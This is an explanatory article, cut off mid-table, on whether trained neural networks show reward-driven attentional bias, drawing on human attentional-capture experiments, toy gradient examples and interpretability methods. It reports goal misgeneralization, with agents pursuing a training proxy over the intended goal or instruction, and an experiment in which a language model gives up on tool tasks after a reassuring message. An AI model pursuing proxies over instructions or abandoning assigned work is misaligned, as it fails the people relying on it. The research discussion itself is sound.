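# Reward-driven attentional bias in trained neural networks

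## What is reward-driven attentional bias, and where does the idea come from?

Reward-driven attentional bias is a fault that a neural network may pick up from its training. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts. Much training uses reward, a score for the network's behaviour that training tries to raise. If some feature of the input, such as a colour, an object or a kind of problem, regularly went with high reward, the network may keep devoting processing to that feature when its instructions concern something else, and do the new task worse as a result.

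The idea comes from experimental psychology. People show a bias of this kind, which psychologists call value-driven attentional capture, and the standard laboratory test for it dates from 2011. Whether neural networks show it too is an open question, and most of the precautions needed to answer it come from the long debate about the bias in people.

### The 2011 experiment

Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) ran a two-phase test in *Value-driven attentional capture*. In the first phase, 26 people looked at displays of six coloured circles. They had to find the one circle that was red or green and press a key to report whether the line inside it was vertical or horizontal. Correct answers earned money. For half the participants, red paid 5 cents on 80 per cent of correct trials and 1 cent on the rest, while green paid at the reverse odds. For the other half, the colours were swapped. Nobody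 told the participants about this, so they had to learn it over 1,008 trials. Because the correct key depended on the line and not the colour, the money could not simply train participants to press a particular key.

Participants earned no money in the second phase. Each display now held one odd shape, either a diamond among circles or a circle among diamonds, and participants reported the line inside it. Every item was a different colour, and the experimenters told participants to ignore colour because it was irrelevant. The odd shape was never red or green, but on half of the 480 trials one of the other items was red or green.

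People took 665 milliseconds (ms) on average to answer when neither colour was present, 673 ms when the low-paying colour was there and 681 ms when the high-paying one was. The high-paying colour therefore slowed them by 16 ms and the low-paying one by 8 ms, with no difference in errors. The delay appeared even in the fastest quarter of responses, so a few lapses are unlikely to have caused it. Attention also seemed to go to the distractor's position. People in a second group took 66 ms longer to respond when the target appeared where the high-paying colour had been on the previous trial, as if they had looked there, left, and were slow to return.

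The 16 ms delay is small. According to Woodman's *Visual attention* (2026), each extra object usually adds 10 to 50 ms to a search for a target defined by two features, such as a red vertical bar, so the old reward slowed people about as much as one more item on the screen would. Rusz and colleagues pooled studies of reward-driven distraction across many designs and found a standardised difference of 0.35, which *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture* (2026) uses as its benchmark. That is a small to moderate effect, and its size explains much of the later difficulty in establishing it reliably.

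### Neither a goal nor a conspicuous object

The brain cannot process everything the eye takes in, so it has to select, and psychologists call this selection attention. Woodman's review describes two uncontroversial influences on it. One is a person's goals. For example, someone looking for a child in a yellow shirt attends to yellow things. The other is how conspicuous an object is, since a single yellow object in a field of blue draws the eye whatever the person is doing.

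The 2011 experiment was designed so that neither participants' goals nor visual salience would draw attention to red or green. The target was never red or green, and participants knew that colour was irrelevant. All six items differed in colour, so red and green did not stand out. As a check, the experimenters gave only the second phase to eight people who had not done the first. They responded in about the same time with neither colour present (698 ms), with red (696 ms) and with green (700 ms).

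Anderson's 2016 review, *The attention habit*, argues that reward history influences attention separately from goals and conspicuousness. The review also reports properties that any comparison with networks will have to account for. How strongly a reward-linked stimulus captures attention depends more on the reward's relative value than on its absolute value. Top rewards ranged from 5 cents to $1.50 across experiments, but the effects were similar in size. The effect can fade when the reward loses its value, as happened with food. Stimuli that people have learned to link with electric shock or losing money also capture attention, so reward may be only one case of something broader.

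### Reward, or only habit?

Another possible explanation is that participants kept searching for red and green despite being told to ignore colour, because they had already done so for a thousand trials. On this account, the bias comes mainly from selection history rather than from the money. Selection history is the tendency of things a person has often picked out before to attract their attention.

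To separate the effect of reward from that of training alone, Anderson and his co-authors repeated the training in 2011 without rewarding individual answers. Ten new people received a flat $25 and saw only whether each answer was right. The former target colours then had no reliable effect on response times, which averaged 602 ms without them, 606 ms with red and 593 ms with green. But ten people is a small sample for detecting an effect of under 20 ms.

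Sha and Jiang (2015), in *Components of reward-driven attentional capture*, tried again with 24 people and got the opposite result. Their participants searched for two target colours over 768 trials with no money, came back the next day for the odd-shape task, and were slower when a former target colour was present. Sha and Jiang attached money to the colours for another 48 people, who found the higher-paying colour faster during training. In the later test, response times with the high-paying colour and with its low-paying or unpaid counterpart differed by 2 ms in one version of the experiment and 7.5 ms in the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. Capture was also not reliably larger after paid training than after unpaid training.

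Anderson and Halpern (2017), in *On the value-dependence of value-driven attentional capture*, answered with larger groups and two explicit criteria. If reward matters, capture should be larger after rewarded training than after the same training without reward, or larger for a high-paying colour than for a low-paying one. Forty participants trained with reward took 688 ms to respond with no former target colour present, 689 ms with the low-paying colour and 698 ms with the high-paying one. Forty trained without reward took 674 ms without a former target colour and 673 ms with one. Both criteria held, and they also held when Anderson and Halpern ran the comparisons that the original paper had left out on the 2011 data.

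To explain why Sha and Jiang got a different result, Anderson and Halpern point to that study's longer training, which gives habit more time to form, and its smaller earnings, a bonus of $2 to $4 compared with about $13. They also mention the computer voice that told unpaid participants when they were wrong, which may itself have worked as a kind of reward or punishment.

The reply is good but does not settle the matter. Its paid and unpaid groups came from different universities, so money was not the only difference between them. By Anderson and Halpern's own calculation, a study of 40 people has only a 55 per cent chance of detecting the gap between high-paying and low-paying colours, so we should expect a mix of positive and null results even if the effect is real. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2013), in *Reward predictions bias attentional selection*, found clear capture in 16 people,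 but the delay was no longer for the high-paying colour (22 ms) than for the low-paying one (25 ms). Capture did grow with the amount people expected to earn on the current trial, even though those earnings were unrelated to the colours, which suggests some link to reward.

Experiments in which people never practised selecting the rewarded feature provide stronger evidence that the bias is not just habit. Bucker and Theeuwes (2016), in *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture*, had people press a key whenever a cross at the centre of the screen rotated. Meanwhile coloured shapes appeared elsewhere, one colour followed by 10 cents and the other by 1 cent, whatever the person did. In a later unpaid search task, the 10-cent colour slowed people more than the 1-cent colour. In a design by Le Pelley and colleagues, the colour of a distractor signalled how much a trial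 was worth, but looking at the distractor forfeited the money. The high-value colour drew attention anyway. In another experiment, people earned money by moving their eyes away from a coloured item. Afterwards they found it harder to look away from that colour than from an unpaid colour they had practised avoiding just as often. If the bias were a trained habit of selection, the paid colour should have been easier to look away from.

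The human results suggest that reward does have a small effect on attention, perhaps around 10 ms in the standard task. Habit can add to this effect, by an amount that seems to depend on details such as the length of training. So when a former target draws attention, in a person or a network, that alone doesn't show that reward is responsible.

### How long it lasts and where it acts

The effect persists after training. In a shorter version of the 2011 experiment, with 240 training trials, 19 of 24 people returned 4 to 21 days later and repeated the odd-shape task with no reminder of the rewards. The high-paying colour still slowed them by 16 ms (630 ms against 614 ms). Anderson and Yantis have since reported capture as much as nine months after training.

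Five experiments with students in Santa Barbara found a less durable effect. In four of them the rewarded colour was irrelevant at test, and only one of those four produced reliable overall slowing relative to an unrewarded former target. That experiment was closest to the usual design, where the target is an odd shape and half of the trials contain no former target colour. When people searched for a new colour instead of an odd shape, the old reward had little or no effect. Where capture did appear, the delay shrank across 1,600 unrewarded trials and was gone in the last hundred. In earlier tests, people had seen the rewarded colour far fewer times, usually 60 to 120. The two sets of findings are compatible if the bias fades little with time alone but a lot with repeated exposure without reward.

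Reward might change how the visual system registers a feature, or how strongly the feature competes for selection afterwards. In *Previously Reward-Associated Stimuli Capture Spatial Attention*, Tankelevitch, Spaak and colleagues (2020) tested these possibilities in 30 people using magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields of brain activity millisecond by millisecond. Participants first learned which symbols earned 250 points, 25 points or nothing. The training had them choose the high-reward and low-reward symbols about equally often, so that both had similar selection histories. In a later task without rewards, the researchers tried to determine from the recordings where a symbol was and which symbol it was.

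The magnetic recordings carried signals for both the symbol's location and its identity. The location signal was stronger for high-reward symbols than for low-reward ones, but only from about 260 ms after the symbol appeared. Reward did not affect the identity signal or the first visual response, which peaked at around 156 ms. People whose behaviour showed more capture also showed a larger reward effect on the location signal. Reward therefore seems to have changed where attention went without changing early sensory processing. The timing is still open to dispute, because some earlier studies with scalp electrodes had found stronger early responses to rewarded items, and failing to detect a change in magnetic recordings is weaker evidence than detecting one.

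### Reward, policy and attention in a network

Carrying the idea over to machines needs some vocabulary, and several of the words are treacherous because psychologists and engineers use them differently.

People in these experiments are rewarded with money, while a network's reward is a number that a scoring rule or another program assigns after each attempt at a task. In this method, called reinforcement learning, the training process adjusts the network so that behaviour with higher scores becomes more likely. This does not require the network to want or enjoy anything. A policy is a trained network that chooses actions from what it observes. It might take in the pixels of a video game and output a joystick move, or take in a camera image and a written command and output the movements of a robot arm.

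The word attention has a technical meaning in one family of networks, transformers, which include today's language models. A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as fragments of words or patches of an image, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every piece gathers information from other pieces. To decide how much to take from each, the layer computes a score for every piece it can read from and converts the scores into weights:

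weight of piece j = exp(score j) / [exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + … + exp(score n)]

The attention weights are positive and sum to one. Three pieces scoring 2, 1 and 0 get weights of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer multiplies the content from each piece by its weight and adds up the results. The weights don't necessarily show what the network attends to in the everyday sense.

Attention weights are not the same thing as attention in psychology. Human attention exists because capacity is limited, but a transformer computes something for every piece of its input at every layer, whatever the weights are. The weights do compete, since they must sum to one, but a layer normally runs many such competitions in parallel, and the next layer runs them all again. A large weight also shows only that a layer read from a piece, and the information it read may have been close to nothing or gone unused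 by later layers. After the first few layers, each piece also carries information from others, so a large weight on the position of the word "red" need not be a response to redness. Many networks have no attention weights at all, including many policies that play video games.

For these reasons, a broader notion is more useful. Processing here covers the network's internal computation on a part of the input, the text it generates about that part, and that part's influence on the final output. Attention weights are only one clue to processing.

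The human experiments measure distraction as a delay, but a network usually does the same amount of arithmetic for any input of a given length, so it has no equivalent of the 16 ms delay. The nearest equivalents are wrong answers, failed actions and, in language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, extra text about the wrong thing.

### Four conditions

With those terms in place, the human design translates into a test. A reward-associated feature is something in the input that went with reward during training. The instructed task is what the network has been told to do with the present input, and a distractor is any part of the input that is irrelevant to that task. A trained network shows reward-driven attentional bias when four things are true:

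1. The feature gained its priority through reward in training.
2. The feature is irrelevant to the present instruction.
3. Processing the feature costs the instructed task something.
4. The same exposure without reward gives a smaller effect.

No published experiment seems to have tested all four conditions in the same network, so the evidence on networks can support or weaken the claim only one condition at a time.

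Suppose engineers train a robot arm by rewarding it for picking up red blocks. They then tell it to pick up a blue cup, but it reaches for a nearby red block.

To meet the first condition, the engineers would need to show that reward caused the network's bias towards red. Red may simply stand out against a grey table, or the network may already have favoured red because of earlier training on photographs. The 2011 experiment used eight newcomers as the comparison for people. For the arm, the comparison is the same network before its reward training.

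The second condition fails if the block is in the way of the cup, because a good policy would then have to account for it. It also fails if the command is vague enough to cover both objects, because the network may then have misinterpreted the command rather than been distracted from it.

The third condition, that performance suffers, makes the bias a fault. If internal measurements show that the block strongly influences the network, but the arm picks up the cup as often and as quickly as it would without the block, the network has processed something irrelevant without performing any worse. People's brains presumably do this all the time.

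The fourth condition, the unpaid control, is hard to apply to networks. Unpaid participants could still learn the task because they understood the instructions and saw whether they were right. A network in reinforcement learning learns only from reward, so without it the arm never learns to pick up blocks. Engineers could train a second arm by imitation learning, in which a network copies demonstrated behaviour without reward, but then the two arms would differ in their whole training method. Sha and Jiang faced a milder form of this problem. They conceded that correct answers might act as a reward even without money, and for a network a correct answer usually is the reward.

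Anderson and Halpern's second criterion is probably the better guide. The engineers could train one arm on red and green blocks equally often, with a large reward for red and a small one for green, and check that it ends up picking up both about equally often. If red later distracts the arm more than green does, practice cannot explain the difference. Repeating the experiment with the larger reward for green would control for any natural advantage of red.

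## How could training on reward make a network favour certain features?

A robot arm that reaches for a red block when told to pick up a blue cup could have learned to do this through ordinary training. Training on reward makes a network give higher priority to whatever has led to above-average reward, and the changes remain after training stops. Whether they cause errors depends mostly on the training tasks. If the rewarded feature and the instruction always pointed to the same object, nothing in training favoured following the instruction over following the feature.

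### A two-item example

A model small enough to work out by hand illustrates the mechanism. Its numbers do not come from any real network.

Suppose a network sees a red item, a, and a green item, b, and attends to one of them at a time. Each item has a score, s_a or s_b. Softmax, the formula given earlier for attention weights, turns these scores into p_a and p_b, which here are the chances of attending to each item.

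Attending to red brings a reward of q_a and attending to green brings q_b, so the average reward is

J = p_a q_a + p_b q_b

Training needs to know how J changes when a score rises slightly. Raising s_a increases red's share at a rate of p_a(1 − p_a), and green's share falls at the same rate, which equals p_a p_b. The gradient for red, meaning the rate at which J changes as s_a rises, is therefore

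p_a(1 − p_a) q_a − p_a p_b q_b = p_a (q_a − J)

An item's score rises if its reward is above the current average and falls if its reward is below it. The score changes faster if the network already attends to the item often.

Suppose both scores start at 0, so that each item has a 50 per cent share, and the reward is 1 for red and 0.2 for green. The average reward is then 0.6. The gradient is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.2 for red and 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.2 for green. One training step of size 1 adds these gradients to the scores, which raises red's share to about 60 per cent. Red's share reaches 69 per cent after a second step and about 92 per cent after ten.

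In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) use the same gradient for a policy choosing among any number of actions. They prove that repeated gradient steps eventually move all the probability to the best action, and that the shortfall in reward shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps.

The example differs from people in how it responds to the scale of rewards, since attentional capture in people depends more on relative than on absolute reward. With two items, the gradient for red also equals p_a p_b (q_a − q_b), so multiplying both rewards by thirty would make the first step thirty times larger. A network would be unaffected by the scale of rewards only if engineers rescaled them before training.

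### From the example to a real network

The same form appears inside transformers. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (Litman, 2025) proves that ordinary training changes an attention score in proportion to the item's current weight times the difference between its utility and the average utility. An item's utility is how much the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, would fall if the layer gave that item slightly more weight. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) reports a matching proof for softmax attention and conjectures that other mechanisms that route information by content follow the same pattern.

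The match is looser than the formulas imply, because a feature's utility is different from the reward it signals. A feature gains attention weight if reading it helps the network do better. A colour that signals a large reward but does not help the network decide what to do would have no utility for choosing actions. Such colours still attract people's attention, as the experiments with unpractised colours showed. They could also attract a network's attention if part of its training involved predicting reward. Many reinforcement-learning systems use the same internal layers to choose actions and to estimate future reward, and a colour that signals reward is useful for the estimate.

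A real network computes the scores of different items from shared weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes. A training step that raises the score of red blocks in one scene will therefore usually raise it in others, so a preference could spread to situations where it does harm.

Neuroscientists had already proposed a model in which reward and attention shape each other. *Generalized attention-weighted reinforcement learning* (Bramlage and Cortese, 2021) describes a version published by Leong and colleagues in 2017. Each feature has a learned value and an attention weight, and the predicted reward is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. When the actual reward differs from the prediction, each value changes by the product of the error, the learning rate and the feature's attention weight.

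Suppose two features both start with a value of 0 and have attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and each value update is scaled by attention. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 1, their values become 0.08 and 0.02. The first feature gets four times the credit, whether or not it had anything to do with the reward. If attention then follows value, this early lead can reinforce itself. *Attention or memory?* (Bramlage and Cortese, 2020) argues that transformer attention works similarly, since a high weight gives a feature more influence on the output and so a larger training update.

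Their 2021 paper shows mathematically that transformer-style attention combined with learning to predict reward is a more general form of the 2017 model. They also trained agents on three Atari games, Pong, DemonAttack and Asteroids, using lists of features, such as the ball's position, instead of pixels. As distractors, they added the features of one or three other copies of the same game, played by a separate agent. In Pong this raised the number of features from 8 to 16 or 32.

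The agent with attention did best overall, although a deep convolutional network without attention weights came close in the harder games. The attention weights separated the features of the agent's own game from the irrelevant copies. Training on reward can therefore shape which features attention favours, and this helps in a fixed task. Bramlage and Cortese did not change which game counted after training, so the result does not show whether the learned preference would interfere with a new task.

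In people, some evidence links the size of the bias to the learning process. Jahfari and Theeuwes (2016), in *Sensitivity to value-driven attention is predicted by how we learn from value*, had 20 people choose between pairs of colours for 300 trials. In the clearest pair, one colour gave the high reward 80 per cent of the time and the other gave it 20 per cent of the time. The participants then searched for a circle among squares, and on half the trials one square had a colour from that pair.

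Jahfari and Theeuwes fitted a standard learning model to each person's choices. After each choice, the model moves the chosen colour's expected value towards the reward received, by a fraction called the learning rate, with separate rates for high and low rewards. People with a higher learning rate for high rewards were slowed more by the high-reward colour, with a correlation of 0.69.

This partly resembles the two-item example, where a larger training step produces a larger bias after the same number of trials. In the example, the bias is the stored score, but in people, neither the final expected value of the high-paying colour nor how often they had chosen it reliably predicted how much it slowed them. The main correlation also disappeared when Jahfari and Theeuwes fitted the model to all three colour pairs instead of only the clearest one. With 20 participants, the reported correlation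 of 0.69 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.35 to 0.85.

### Adding an instruction

In the two-item example, the scores differ by about 3 after sixteen training steps. Suppose an instruction to attend to green adds 4 to green's score. Only the difference between scores affects the shares, so we can set green's learned score to 0 and red's to 3. The instruction then raises green's total to 4.

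The instructed item gets the most attention, but the red item still gets exp(3) / [exp(4) + exp(3)], or about 27 per cent. If red's learned score had been 0, it would have got about 2 per cent. A network that attends to one item at a time would choose the wrong one in roughly a quarter of cases. In a transformer layer, 27 per cent of the attention-weighted input would come from the wrong item. Later layers might discard that input, so the figure doesn't show that the network would do worse on the instructed task.

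The calculation assumes that the effects of the instruction and of past reward add together. This works reasonably well as a description of where people look. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *From Visual Search to Movement Control*, modelled 114,232 first eye movements by 333 people searching for a known target. They gave each item a priority equal to a weighted sum of how much it stood out (fitted weight −0.05), how well it matched the target (1.34), and whether recent targets had appeared in the same place (2.09). The model predicted the eye movements of people outside the fitting data better than a baseline built from the consistency between human viewers. Its history term records past target locations, not reward, so it supports adding a history score to a goal score but gives no estimate of how large a reward score should be.

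The bias would last because engineers usually train a network, stop changing its weights and then put it to use. The learned score of 3 comes from those weights, so using the network a million times without reward would not reduce it. In people, by contrast, the effect can fade with repeated unrewarded exposure.

A network with a memory that updates during use could behave more like people. Zhang and Cao gave a simulated agent a running record of recent goal locations. While 70 per cent of goals appeared on the left, the agent drifted left by about 39 pixels on average before each goal appeared. The drift went away when goals became equally likely on both sides. This did not require changes to the agent's trained weights, but Zhang and Cao had built in the memory and set its strength by hand.

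More training can reduce a bias stored in the weights if the new tasks reward only the instructed item. Suppose red starts at its 27 per cent share, and selecting green gives a reward of 1 while selecting red gives 0. Red's gradient is 0.27 × (0 − 0.73), or about −0.2, and green's is about +0.2. One step of size 1 cuts red's share to 20 per cent, and ten steps cut it to about 5 per cent. Progress then slows because each change is proportional to red's shrinking share, so reaching 2 per cent takes about 28 steps in total.

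By then red's learned score has fallen only from 3 to 1.5. The rest of the improvement comes from the instruction's score rising from 4 to 5.5. If a differently worded instruction still contributed only 4, red would get nearly 8 per cent. Retraining can therefore mask part of a preference by strengthening the response to the instructions used in retraining.

Escape from a poor policy can also be much slower when the network rarely tries the better option. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give an example with three options that have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and are initially chosen 1, 5 and 94 per cent of the time. Ordinary training needs over 7,000 steps to escape, because the best option's score grows at a rate proportional to how often it is chosen. Mei and colleagues had found that training converges quickly if the best option starts at 5 per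 cent and the second-best at 1. How long a learned preference survives further training may therefore depend heavily on where that training starts.

### When the instruction and the reward agree

Attention scores can depend on the instruction as well as the item. A network could therefore learn to favour red blocks only when the command mentions them, instead of giving red the same score for every instruction, as in the example so far. It would then get the benefits of reward learning without the distraction.

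Whether training produces this more selective behaviour depends on the tasks. If every command in training was "pick up the red block", then "do what the command says" and "go to red" led to the same actions and earned the same reward, so no amount of such training can separate the two rules. They lead to different actions only when someone asks for something else, such as a blue cup, with a red block nearby.

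Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, formalise the problem. They compare the designer's intended goal with a proxy goal, which leads to the same behaviour in most training situations but not in some others. They call a situation non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal. Such situations never provide a training signal against the proxy.

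Training may still produce a policy that pursues the proxy even when a few training situations distinguish the proxy from the goal. Suppose the command and the red block agree in 98 per cent of training tasks, and reward ranges from 0 to 1. A policy that always goes for red then falls at most 0.02 short of the best possible average reward, so training that tolerates a shortfall of 0.02 would accept it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in general, when the proportion of distinguishing situations is no larger than the tolerated shortfall, some policy that training would accept pursues the proxy in later use. Their theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

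They also tested it in simulated mazes, where a mouse earned reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In one set of mazes the cheese usually lay on a dish, which made the dish a proxy for reward, though reaching the dish itself earned nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then separated the cheese from the dish. Agents generally went for the cheese if the two had been apart in at least about 1 per cent of training mazes. In two other tasks, agents given ordinary training still followed the proxy until it was separated from the rewarded goal in about 10 per cent of the mazes. The same paper notes that 2 per cent was enough in an earlier experiment with a modified version of the video game CoinRun.

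These agents had no instructions, so the mazes test only the part of the argument about confounded goals. The results suggest that a modest number of well-chosen exceptions can matter more than a lot of extra training. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a confounded proxy is necessary for this kind of failure but not sufficient. The outcome also depends on which rule the network and its training method learn more easily. Proxies may be easier to learn, for example because they provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal.

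For robots that take commands in words, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, put a limit on how much the command can matter during training:

0 ≤ I(a;ℓ|v) ≤ H(ℓ|v)

Here v is the robot's view, ℓ is the instruction and a is the action (no longer the red item). H(ℓ|v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the view. I(a;ℓ|v) is the information the instruction adds about the action once the view is known. The bound holds because I(a;ℓ|v) equals H(ℓ|v) minus the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing both the view and the action, and that remainder cannot be negative.

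If the view always reveals the instruction, both quantities are zero and the instruction adds no information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a visible drawer, where the instruction will almost certainly be to open or close it. If one instruction goes with a particular view 99 per cent of the time and a single alternative goes with it the other 1 per cent, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss.

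Robot data often looks like this because a single instruction covers a whole recorded movement, as the same group explained in an earlier paper, *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). A recording may contain hundreds of camera frames but only one sentence, and frames that look alike rarely come with different sentences. Xu and colleagues therefore assume, without measuring it, that H(ℓ|v) is at most a small number ε. Under this assumption, a policy that ignores language can have a training loss at most ε higher than one that uses it.

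They derived this result for imitation learning, where the loss measures how well the network predicts the actions in human or scripted demonstrations. The inequality holds for any combination of views, instructions and actions, but the conclusion about loss does not directly apply to reward. For reward, the closest equivalent is the 98 per cent calculation, in which a policy that guesses the command from the scene loses very little reward. Both arguments show that a network can ignore the instruction during training with little penalty. Experiments are needed to establish whether a network actually does so, as some robot policies seem to.

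### The same bias without reward

The robot result also shows that it will be hard to attribute a preference to reward in particular, because imitation can create the same preference. In the two-item example, imitation does so faster. If the demonstrations always pick red, the gradient for red's score is 1 − p_a, which is 0.5 at the start, compared with 0.2 under reward. One step of size 1 raises red's share from 50 to 73 per cent.

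The example does support the comparison between high and low rewards that Anderson and Halpern proposed for people. Suppose training shows red and green separately, each beside a grey item that gives no reward and whose score stays at 0. The reward is 1 for choosing red and 0.2 for choosing green. After 1,000 steps of size 1, the network chooses red 99.9 per cent of the time and green about 99.5 per cent, so it has had nearly equal practice at selecting each. Red's score is still higher, at about 6.9 compared with 5.2 for green, because it rose faster early on.

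If an instruction then gives some other target a score of 8, red would take about 25 per cent of attention as a distractor and green about 6 per cent. More training would barely narrow the gap between the scores, which settles at about 1.6, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two rewards. In a real network, red and green would share many weights, and some of what the network learned about one would carry over to the other. The difference could then be much smaller, so an experiment that failed to find it would not rule out an effect of reward.

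## How can such a bias be measured inside a network?

In the two-item example, the learned preference was a single score that anyone could read. A real network spreads what it has learned over millions or billions of weights, none of which is labeled "red", so researchers have to infer how much processing a feature receives. Attention weights are the easiest evidence to collect but also the weakest. Saliency maps come closer to measuring a feature's influence on the output. Interventions, in which researchers change the network or its input and observe the effect, give the strongest evidence about causes.

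All of these measures describe a network after training, so they cannot show whether reward produced a preference. A full test also has to compare networks that were trained differently.

### Attention weights

Researchers can record the attention weights a transformer computes each time it runs, but it is difficult to reduce them to a few meaningful numbers. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, studied simulated driving policies that take in 280 tokens, or pieces of input, at each time step. Of these, 200 describe points on the road, 40 describe nearby road users, 25 describe traffic lights, 10 mark the planned route and 5 describe the car itself. Sixteen learned vectors each attend to all 280 tokens through several attention heads, which run in parallel. The researchers took the weights from the first attention layer, averaged them over the vectors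 and heads, and added up the weights in each category.

In the policy with the fullest set of rewards, road points received about 52 per cent of the attention and the route about 16 per cent. The road seems three times as important, but it also has 200 of the 280 tokens, so it would get 71 per cent if the network spread its attention evenly. The correction is to divide:

normalised attention = category's share of attention / category's share of tokens

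A value of 1 means that a category gets as much attention as it would if attention were spread evenly. The road scores 0.73 and the route 4.56, so a route token received about six times as much attention as a road token.

A similar problem would affect the robot arm. If the red block covers thirty patches of the camera image and the blue cup covers five, the block will take most of the attention even if the network has no preference for red. The normalised figure is the better guide to preference, but the raw share still matters for task performance, because thirty patches that each draw a little attention can leave too little for five important ones.

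Position also distorts the weights. Transformers tend to put a lot of attention on the first few tokens of a text whatever those tokens mean, a pattern called the attention sink. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) measured how attention falls with distance in small language models. In one model, attention to the token 100 places back was about 3.7 times attention to the token five places back, because the distant token was at the start of the text. A reward-associated word at the start of a prompt could get high attention for the same reason, so a test should vary where the word appears.

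Even a carefully corrected attention weight may be a poor guide to what drives the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts two results from 2019. Jain and Wallace constructed attention patterns that differed greatly from the learned ones but produced identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily attended tokens often changed little, while removing lightly attended ones sometimes ruined the result. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention weights can still be informative if researchers validate them properly. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a transformer trained on a number theory problem. The input position with the largest causal effect on the output received less than 1 per cent of the attention in the part of the network the paper compares. One of the two most heavily attended positions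 was not among the ten with the largest effects.

Dangal and Shakya changed attention weights directly by adding a bonus to the scores of punctuation marks and short grammatical words, which earlier work had suggested were important for carrying context. Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent, but predictions did not improve in two of the four models. A third showed preliminary signs of harm, and the effects in the fourth roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five places back, so their null results at longer distances are less certain.

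### A message that drew attention and did nothing

The clearest mismatch between attention and behaviour comes from Santana and Vico's *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave a language model with four billion weights 50 tasks that required a command-line tool, and broke the tool so that every command failed. Once the model had made at least five failed attempts and its uncertainty about its next word had risen, they inserted a message into the conversation.

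The experiment had 300 runs, covering five versions of the message and a condition with no message. One version told the model in the first person that the failure was not its fault and that it could stop if it wanted. Another contained the same words in random order. Santana and Vico measured attention from the last 50 tokens of the model's output to the message, using the last layer that computes full attention.

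| Message | Attention to the message | Runs in which the model gave up |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% |
| Technical notice, impersonal | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical notice, first person | 0.295 | 12% |
| Reassurance, first person | 0.427 | 36% |
| Reassurance, impersonal | 0.466 | 14% |
| Reassurance, words scrambled | 0.548 | 8% |

The scrambled message received the most attention, but the model gave up no more often than it did with no message. The message that did change the model's behaviour ranked third in attention. Santana and Vico suggest that attention depended on how surprising the wording was.

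The comparison between the scrambled and unscrambled versions is fairly clean, because both contain the same words. But the study covers one layer of one small model, and the ranking of the messages might differ in other layers. None of the messages had any link to past reward. The result is still a reason for studies of reward-driven bias to check the third condition, that the feature must impair performance on the instructed task, because a distractor could take more than half of a layer's attention without doing so.

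### Saliency maps and the attention profile

A saliency map estimates how much each part of an input influenced a network's output. It also works for networks without attention weights. One way to make a map is to calculate how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output. Another is to blur small patches of the image in turn and record how the output changes.

A third method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the output score, which it treats as the total relevance. It divides this total among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to how much each contributed, then repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The propagation rules are designed to keep the total relevance the same at each step.

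The result is a heatmap, which is easy to over-interpret. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims, spread across 11 papers, that relied on saliency maps. All 46 equated the highlighted areas with the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three, or 7 per cent, came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

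Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations of this kind themselves. In the game Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, a highlighted gap in the wall had suggested that the agent was aiming for it. When they moved the bricks sideways, the highlight faded or strengthened depending on the gap's position. This should not have happened if the agent had learned to aim at gaps in general.

Another of their tests used the on-screen score in the game Amidar, which is tied to reward by design. The score was often as salient as the agent's own character. The researchers froze the displayed score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the points the agent earned by varying amounts, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same pattern over time in each case. The correlation between changes in saliency and changes in points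 earned was only 0.04 to 0.27, so the saliency map did not show when altering the score display hurt the agent.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to make saliency less open to interpretation by turning maps into numbers. Their attention profile gives each object a value:

h(o) = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_k R_k(x) · R_o,k(x)

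Here o is an object such as a ball or a paddle. The sum over x runs through the N inputs, 50 in the main analyses, and the sum over k runs through the neurons in the network's last hidden layer, just before the output. R_k(x) is the relevance of neuron k to the output for input x, and R_o,k(x) is the relevance of the object to that neuron, added up over all the object's pixels. To save time and reduce noise, Beylier and colleagues use only the smallest set of neurons that accounts for at least 90 per cent of the relevance.

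An example with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Suppose a camera image contains a blue cup and a red block, and the last hidden layer has three neurons with relevance 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The first two cover 95 per cent, so the third drops out. Tracing each remaining neuron back to the pixels gives:

| | Relevance to the output | From the cup | From the block | From the background |
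|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

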